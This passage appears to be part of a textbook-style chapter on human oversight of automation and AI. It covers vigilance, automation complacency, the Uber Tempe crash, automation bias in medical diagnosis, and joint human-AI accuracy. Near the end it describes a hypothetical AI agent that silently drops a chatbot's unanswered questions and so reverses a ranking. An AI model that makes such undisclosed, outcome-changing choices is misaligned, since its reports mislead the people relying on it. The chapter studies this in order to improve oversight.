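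If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, she should catch about 74 errors. But she will also reject about 890 correct outputs, so only one objection in 13 will be justified. An employer who wants her to catch errors has to accept these false alarms. If her manager complains about every needless objection, she will learn to raise her criterion and more errors will get through.

The operator will look worse at catching errors as the system improves. When the error rate falls to 0.1%, she should catch only 31% of errors, even though a miss does as much harm as before. The improvement is still worth having, because about seven errors get through in every 10,000 outputs instead of about 26. But a company that still assumes its operators catch three-quarters of errors will greatly overestimate the share they catch.

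A sensitivity of 2 is also a generous assumption. It corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92, whereas people who read ordinary explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment reached 0.60 at best. That implies a sensitivity of roughly 0.36. At that sensitivity and a 1% error rate, even an operator for whom a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should catch only about 4% of errors. She would benefit more from help in recognising errors than from trying harder.

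Experiments suggest that the rarity of targets mainly changes people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that researchers published striking results and left others unpublished.

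Some of the misses may be lapses of attention, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. The two findings can be reconciled, because a daydreamer who keeps pressing "nothing there" catches fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, which is partly what a stricter criterion would produce. The distinction still matters to an employer, since telling people how serious misses are should change their criterion but may not stop them daydreaming.

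Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They want overseers to detect unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Someone good at one may be bad at the other. A recruiter can often see that a system has misread a CV, but a single rejected applicant rarely shows whether the system discriminates. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring fairness across many decisions.

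Langer and colleagues describe effective oversight as reliable detection followed by effective intervention, and say that reliable detection depends on both sensitivity and criterion. An overall accuracy score can hide differences in criterion. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), forensic analysts who use AI to find suspects can demand different amounts of evidence depending on how the system's output is presented, yet perform equally well overall. If two offices presented the output differently, one could overlook more suspects while the other accused more innocent people.

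### Watching less

Mackworth's volunteers only had to watch. Most operators have other work, and automated systems exist partly to free them for it. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how other work affects monitoring. Participants in a flight simulation kept a moving target centred, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. An automated routine normally corrected faults on the gauges, but participants had to step in when it failed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

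After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people in both conditions detected failures very well. The failures were therefore not hard to see, and busy participants apparently shifted their attention away from the gauges once the automation seemed predictable.

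In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out a model of how this happens. An operator's attitude to automation and the system's record of reliability affect how inclined she is to leave the system alone. When she is busy, she looks less often at the information she would need to check it. The system is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and she takes this as evidence that she can look even less often. They call this "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure interrupts the cycle, and her trust then recovers only slowly. The same shift of attention can lead operators to follow wrong advice.

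Later experiments found similar effects in people who do such work for a living. Pilots with an average of about 440 flight hours caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a realistic simulation from 2005, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them several minutes ahead of possible conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

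### When checking less is sensible

Researchers call this behaviour **automation complacency**, but they disagree about what complacency means. NASA's incident-reporting system defines it as a state of self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Parasuraman and colleagues instead measured whether operators detected malfunctions less well than under manual control. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that poorer detection does not show that an operator is complacent. An operator with three tasks should spend less time on the one that seldom needs her, and she will miss some failures even if she divides her time perfectly.

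On their view, a person is complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal operator would. Moray later called those who check too often "sceptical" and those who check as often as they should "eutactic". This definition is better for designing jobs, because it distinguishes a fault in the operator from an unavoidable result of giving her three tasks. But using it requires working out how often the ideal operator would check.

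*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modelled the best pattern of checking for a simulated flight with one automated task. In the model, that pattern did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The paper then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more "expensive", and so worse, way than others. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's participants also checked their diagnostic aid less thoroughly than they should have, even after seeing it fail. So at least some of the reduction in checking is a mistake, though neither result shows that all of it is.

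A simple rule captures Moray and Inagaki's point. An operator should check an output if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose an AI system drafts reports, 0.5% of which contain a serious error. A check takes two minutes and catches 60% of these errors, and an error that gets through takes 500 minutes to fix. On average, a check saves 0.005 × 0.6 × 500 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than the two minutes it takes, so the operator should skip it. But if the true error rate is 2%, a check saves six minutes on average, and an operator who skips it because she believes the rate is 0.5% loses an average of four minutes per report.

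The break-even point is an error rate of about 0.67%, and she will find it hard to learn from experience whether the actual rate is above or below it. Suppose the rate is 2% and she checks 100 reports. Because her checks catch only 60% of errors, there is a 30% chance that she finds none. She would need about 750 checks without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below the break-even point, and few people would carry on that long. Once she stops checking, she also stops collecting evidence, and she may not hear about the errors that get through unless someone complains.

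The chance of catching an error matters as much as the error rate. If the operator's checks catch only 10% of errors, as in the example of the operator who minimised her total mistakes, a check saves only one minute even at a 2% error rate. An operator who cannot see errors therefore has a good reason to stop looking for them. Fatigue can also lead people to stop checking. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a driver whose vigilance has declined is likely to stop monitoring an automated car and turn to other activities.

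The rule also leaves out who bears the loss. An operator may save herself two minutes while someone else loses the 500. When an error could kill someone, hardly any saving of effort would justify not looking.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

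The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it discarded her previous positions each time. As a result, it never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, both to guard against false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. In a simulation, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.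 In signal detection terms, Uber had given the software a strict criterion and was relying on the operator to catch what it missed.

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break when the car passed through the same stretch of road earlier in the trip.

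The stream had been running for the whole 39 minutes that the car spent on public roads, so her attention was divided from the start and this was hardly a vigilance decrement. Moray and Inagaki's argument cannot excuse her either, because watching the road was her main task and the burden on her was small compared with the possible loss of a life.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummies that moved into the car's path. She also told investigators that she often met jaywalkers while operating the cars. But she had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and may have felt more reassured by that than she should have. If the system made a potentially fatal error once in 1,000 trips, an operator would have a 93% chance of completing 73 trips without seeing one.

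The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had contributed by failing to guard against such complacency. The cars had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it.

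Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash before it happened. She had received a reward for her performance a few months before the crash. Finding 18 violations with so little checking gave Uber good evidence that its operators were not watching as it assumed, and it should have treated this as a failure of the safety system as well as a disciplinary matter.

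### What helps

**Breaks** have been studied the longest. In Mackworth's experiments, performance declined when people watched continuously, but not when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. In 2015 William Helton and Paul Russell interrupted a vigilance task with either a rest or another task, and people performed best afterwards if they had rested. This is a reason to doubt the value of **rotation**, in which operators move from one screen to another, though there is less direct evidence about it. Rotation from a screen to a different kind of work may be more useful. European aviation rules state that airport screeners should not normally study X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch.

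Uber was much less strict. Before the Tempe crash, it required a break only after four and a half hours of driving. Afterwards it required one after two hours and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Mackworth's volunteers had got worse well before two hours. But no reasonable schedule of breaks would have prevented the crash, which happened within 45 minutes after the operator started driving.

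Supervision is more relevant for people who have stopped watching. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem. They would probably have stopped a driver from watching television, but a camera that tracks gaze cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

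*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for reducing the low-prevalence effect. Pairs who searched together found no more rare targets, and forcing people to respond more slowly did not help either. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then found more rare targets in the long stretches between bursts, but they also raised more false alarms.

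The success of the bursts is the main argument for **planted targets**, known errors that an employer mixes in with real outputs. Airports already do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. If an employer adds 1,000 planted errors to the 10,000 real outputs checked by the operator with a sensitivity of 2 who weighs all mistakes equally, errors make up 10% of what she sees instead of 1%. Signal detection theory predicts that if she adjusts her criterion to this, she will catch about 46 of the 100 real errors instead of 10, but wrongly reject about 177 correct outputs instead of five. She also has 10% more outputs to check.

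Planting errors to keep operators attentive only works if the planted errors resemble real ones. An operator who can recognise planted errors by their style will learn to catch those and go on approving the real ones. The employer must also remove every planted error before the work is used. There may be simpler ways to get the same result. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cancers did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A hospital that can afford a second reader may therefore gain little by switching to planted cancers, but an employer who cannot afford one has more reason to try planted errors, and can also use them to test whether its operators are catching anything.

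**Feedback** can increase or reduce the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which probably strengthened their expectation of finding nothing. An operator who hears after each approval that the output was fine may come to look less carefully for the same reason. In Wolfe's experiments, feedback helped because people received it during the bursts, when there was often something to find. Other researchers have reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. An employer would struggle to keep this up for long, and operators who found out would have good reason to ignore its feedback.

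Another option is to hand tasks back to the operator for a time. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues call this adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested it with a flight simulation like the one from 1993. They gave some participants manual control of the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the session. When the automation resumed, these participants detected more of its failures than people who had only watched.

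A radiologist could read some scans without the AI system in much the same way, or a translator could translate a few pages from scratch. The employer loses some of the time that the system was supposed to save. The method also works only if the operator can still do the task alone, so it can't be used with systems that handle thousands of cases a minute or do work that nobody in the organisation could do by hand.

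## Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

An operator can look carefully at an output and still accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Her reliance is appropriate when she accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Researchers have paid more attention to people who accept too much, but when a system is good, people who reject too much can do more damage.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an **omission error**, the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. In a **commission error**, the operator follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.

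Automation complacency concerns how much a person checks, and it can occur without automation bias. The Uber operator in Tempe was complacent when she looked away from the road earlier in her trip, but nothing went wrong then and there was no bad output for her to follow.

People can also give up a right answer after checking the evidence for a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them answers from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources. The doctors rated whether each source CORA had chosen supported its answer, and could then change their own. In 23 cases, a doctor who had been right judged that a source supported a wrong answer from CORA, and in 15 of these the doctor gave up the right answer.

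### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is the classic demonstration that people with an imperfect aid make both kinds of error. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes such an experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

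Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the students without it. But the aid alone handled 88 correctly, so the students added almost nothing to it. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this, because on average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Evidently, people do not always look for a system's mistakes, even when they know it makes them.

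Skitka then examined whether people who make commission errors see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In one questionnaire, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They read how reliable each source was, and most followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people mostly make these errors because they don't look at the contrary evidence. The support for this is indirect, since the students were given both readings and weren't actually flying. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also made errors after looking at the evidence. Still, the questionnaire suggests that a busy operator will benefit from having the contrary evidence next to the advice.

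### How advice changes a judgement

Advice can influence an operator before she decides whether to trust it. The answer she sees first becomes an **anchor**, a starting point from which she adjusts too little. Suppose a radiologist would have rated a scan 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion, but first sees the software's rating of 4. She may settle on 3 and believe she has corrected the software.

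AI advice also affects where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. The 12 radiologists in the study detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it, according to the Radiological Society of North America. But a narrower search is a problem when the cancer is in an area the AI didn't flag.

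The operator may also interpret unclear evidence to fit the advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. Some of the AI's false findings were harmless variations in anatomy, such as a widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when they saw the AI's marks.

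Operators can also misremember evidence in ways that fit their decisions. In one flight-simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that were absent. An accident investigator who relies on the operator's account may therefore hear about evidence that never existed.

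### Faulty advice in medicine

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

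| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice. No radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated and that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice.

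*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided reading with AI-assisted reading. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again with commercial AI software six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when using the software, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

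On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and only 21% without it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The software displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with scores of only 35% and 10%. Six readers marked something suspicious in it when reading alone, but only two did so with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers may also have applied a stricter criterion throughout the second round, in which case the missing marks do not account for the whole fall in detection.

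Randomised trials have found similar harm from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The loss was presumably larger on the three cases with errors, since the second group received unaltered advice on the other three.

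People may agree with a system's wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the leading suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and AI systems. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8% figure, though in so small a study it could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped: doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with it and 62.3%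 without it. One author works for the assistant's maker.

The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the system is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition, adopting the AI's error harmed the diagnosis in 12 of them, which is a tenth of the wrong predictions but only about 0.2% of all observations. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw wrong advice much more often, in 30% of the main set. To estimate the harm, a hospital needs to know both how often the advice is wrong and how often doctors follow it when it is.

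### What experience changes

Experienced people resist false findings better. In the aneurysm study, the very experienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without false AI marks. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most inclined to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Someone who has seen thousands of harmless variations has a reason to reject a false mark, while a novice may have only a vague doubt.

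Experience seems to offer less protection against omission errors. The screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study had many years of experience, but they still missed far more of the cancers that the software had not marked. This may be because a false mark gives an expert something specific to examine and reject. Without a mark, even an expert who would recognise the cancer immediately has to look in the right place first.

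Novices also have more to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. Employers have a difficult choice, because the staff who benefit most from a system are also the least able to catch its errors.

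### Overriding a system that is right

People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Half of the doctors used a language model, and the other half had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Some of the same researchers later suggested that the doctors were not skilled enough at prompting the model, so in some cases they may never have seen its best answers rather than rejected them.

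In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, every doctor saw CORA's answer, so prompting cannot explain the results. In 171 decisions, the doctors were initially wrong when CORA was right, and they did not adopt its answer in 61 of these. In another 48, they were initially right when CORA was wrong, and they abandoned the right answer in 17. The paper's title warns of false reliance, but the doctors lost more than three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, while the paper's figures imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions.

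In 2023 Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found similar evidence among American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% performed better. The judges often had information that the algorithm lacked, but most evidently could not turn it into better decisions.

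Overrides can work well, though. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline in the United States where a technical fault had caused some displayed risk scores to be wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could also see information about the family, which gave them a chance to notice that a score did not fit.

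*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that police officers in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend. The paper calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone does not show bias, since officers should agree with the tool when it is right. The paper also says that officials may follow a tool against their own judgement because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it proves to have been correct.

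### Do overseers correct discrimination?

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this expectation with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory.

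In a first account of the results, the Centre's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) added that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but the overseers' own biases still influenced those decisions.

Overseers who follow fair and unfair advice equally often are mixing their own preferences with the system's. Suppose a system invites men to interview at a rate 10 percentage points higher than that of equally qualified women, and a recruiter deciding alone would favour men by 4 points. If she follows the system in a random half of cases, the final gap is 7 points, so her oversight reduces discrimination. But if her employer switches to a system with no gap, the same behaviour produces a gap of 2 points, all from her own decisions. She reduces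 discrimination when the system is more biased than she is and adds to it when she is more biased, and she can do either without recognising any unfair recommendation.

An employer should therefore measure the final decisions, because a fairness audit of the system alone would miss the 2 points that the recruiter adds.

### Joint accuracy

The same reasoning applies to errors in general. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A reviewer keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the two together is

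0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885,

or 88.5%, which is lower than the system's accuracy alone. In 1,000 cases, she repairs 30 wrong answers and spoils 45 right ones. She may sincerely remember 30 occasions on which she saved the day, and unless someone tells her how the other cases turned out, she will not know about the 45.

If *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *r* the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes, she improves accuracy only if

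(1 − *a*)*c* > *a* × *r*.

If a system is 90% accurate, a reviewer raises accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. If she changes 5% of the right answers, she must correct more than 45% of the wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, the ratio is 99 to 1, and a reviewer who changed 5% of the right answers would lower accuracy even if she corrected every wrong one. So when an employer replaces a system with a better one, a reviewer who used to raise accuracy can start to lower it without changing how she works.

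The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an uncorrected error is more than one and a half times as bad as a right answer wrongly overturned, the reviewer in the example is worth having. Joint accuracy is therefore a poor measure for an operator whose job is to prevent rare disasters, but a reasonable one for a doctor choosing between diagnoses.

Whether a study finds a gain or a loss also depends on what researchers compare the pair with. If the reviewer would be right 75% of the time alone, the pair would be 13.5 points more accurate than the reviewer alone but 1.5 points less accurate than the system alone.

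In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense, because someone who is better at a task than the system is also more likely to recognise its mistakes. Combinations did worst on decisions, such as classifying images or making forecasts, and showed more promise in creating content.

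Most of those experiments predate today's language models, which are much better, but later research in medicine has had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that doctors with language models outperform doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias. Randomised trials have not shown that doctors with a model reliably beat the model alone. In one trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with a customised version of GPT-4. The model alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on the analysis, which was not significantly better than the doctors who used it.

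### Judging before seeing the advice

The first answer an operator sees may become an anchor, so she could write down her own before seeing the model's. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But the trial was a poor test of protection against bad advice, because the model was usually right and anchoring on a right answer does no harm.

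Judging first also created a problem because the doctors pasted their answers into the model together with the case, and the model anchored on them despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of cases, the model's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Submitting the case without her own answer would get her a real second opinion.

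An earlier experiment suggests that judging first makes people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the example above, suppose that judging first raises the share of errors the reviewer corrects from 30% to 45%, but lowers the share of right answers she keeps from 95% to 90%. She would correct 50% more errors, but joint accuracy would fall from 88.5% to 85.5%.

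Judging first may still be worthwhile because it leaves a record. An employer who has the operator's first answer, the system's answer and the final decision can find out whether she tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, as Chanda and colleagues did with their doctors.

### Making people think

**Cognitive forcing** means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were shown the suggestion with an explanation straight away (explanations can make people more inclined to accept an answer). But people liked the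 most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. Employers who introduce such designs should expect staff to look for ways around them.

Merely telling people to check does little. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some of them, and told some during training that they must verify every instruction. Neither reduced errors. Explaining omission and commission errors to students beforehand lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It did not reduce omission errors, where the aid doesn't announce the event and so gives people no instruction that could remind them of their training.

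A more promising method is to tell people which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three other language models. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

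That is about half of what doctors lost to faulty advice in the Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different models and the comparison is rough. The traffic light directs doctors' suspicion at particular answers, so it need not make them reject more of the right ones. However, it depends on other language models, which may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted but could share ChatGPT's own misconceptions. A green light on a wrong answer would make matters worse.

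### A second reader

Whether a second person catches what the first one misses depends on what the second person sees. In half of the sessions in Skitka's second experiment, a crew of two shared responsibility for monitoring the same screen with the same aid. These crews made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. The co-pilots were also busy solving arithmetic problems, but the aid gave both crew members the same reason to stop checking the screen.

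The cancers that the software missed in Taib and colleagues' study illustrate how much independence could help. Suppose that every reader detects 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it, that a cancer counts as found if either of two readers detects it, and that the two readers' misses are otherwise unrelated. Two readers working without the software would together find about 92% of these cancers. Two readers using it would find 63%, fewer than one reader working without it. If only one of the two used it, they would find 82%.

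Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the true figures would be lower. A second reader also adds false alarms and costs a salary. But a hospital that pays for two readers would still catch more of these cancers if one of them recorded her own reading before seeing the software's marks.

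## Understanding what the system is doing

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's mark on a scan can look at the scan again, but an operator who has supervised an AI agent through an hour of work has much more to review. The agent has read files, run commands and made dozens of small choices, and the operator can judge the result only if she knows which of those choices mattered.

Suppose a company is choosing between two customer service chatbots, and an employee asks an agent to test both on the same 1,000 questions. Chatbot A gets 810 right and 90 wrong, and doesn't answer the other 100. Chatbot B answers every question and gets 850 right. If a missing answer counts as a failure, B wins by 85% to 81%. But the agent removes incomplete records before it calculates the scores, as analysts often do. A's score is then 810 out of 900, or 90%, so the agent recommends A.

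The agent broke no instruction, since nobody had told it how to treat missing answers. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, where an agent has no rule for unanswered questions and its choice of how to treat them reverses a ranking of models. They point out that such a choice can be reasonable and still need the user's judgement.

### Perceiving, comprehending and predicting

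The employee needs **situation awareness**. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, divided it into three levels in 1995: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

To perceive the problem in the chatbot test, the employee has to notice that the agent deleted 100 records and that all of them came from A. The deletion may appear as a single line in a long log. To comprehend the problem, she has to see that the deletion rewards a chatbot for not answering. She can then predict that the agent will recommend A, and that one customer in ten may get no reply if the company follows the recommendation.

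The operator can go wrong at any level. She may see the deletion and mistake it for routine cleaning. Or she may understand the deletion but not expect the agent to use the shortened file an hour later, when it compares the chatbots' running costs.

Psychologists have criticised Endsley's model for separating processes that are closely intertwined. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one critic called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". In a rival account, people's expectations guide where they look, and what they find changes their expectations. This fits the example rather well, because an employee who doesn't expect records to disappear has no reason to count them. Endsley's three levels are still a handy checklist for deciding what an operator should know.

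*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. Awareness does not guarantee good performance, however, because an operator can understand a problem and still be unable to do anything about it.

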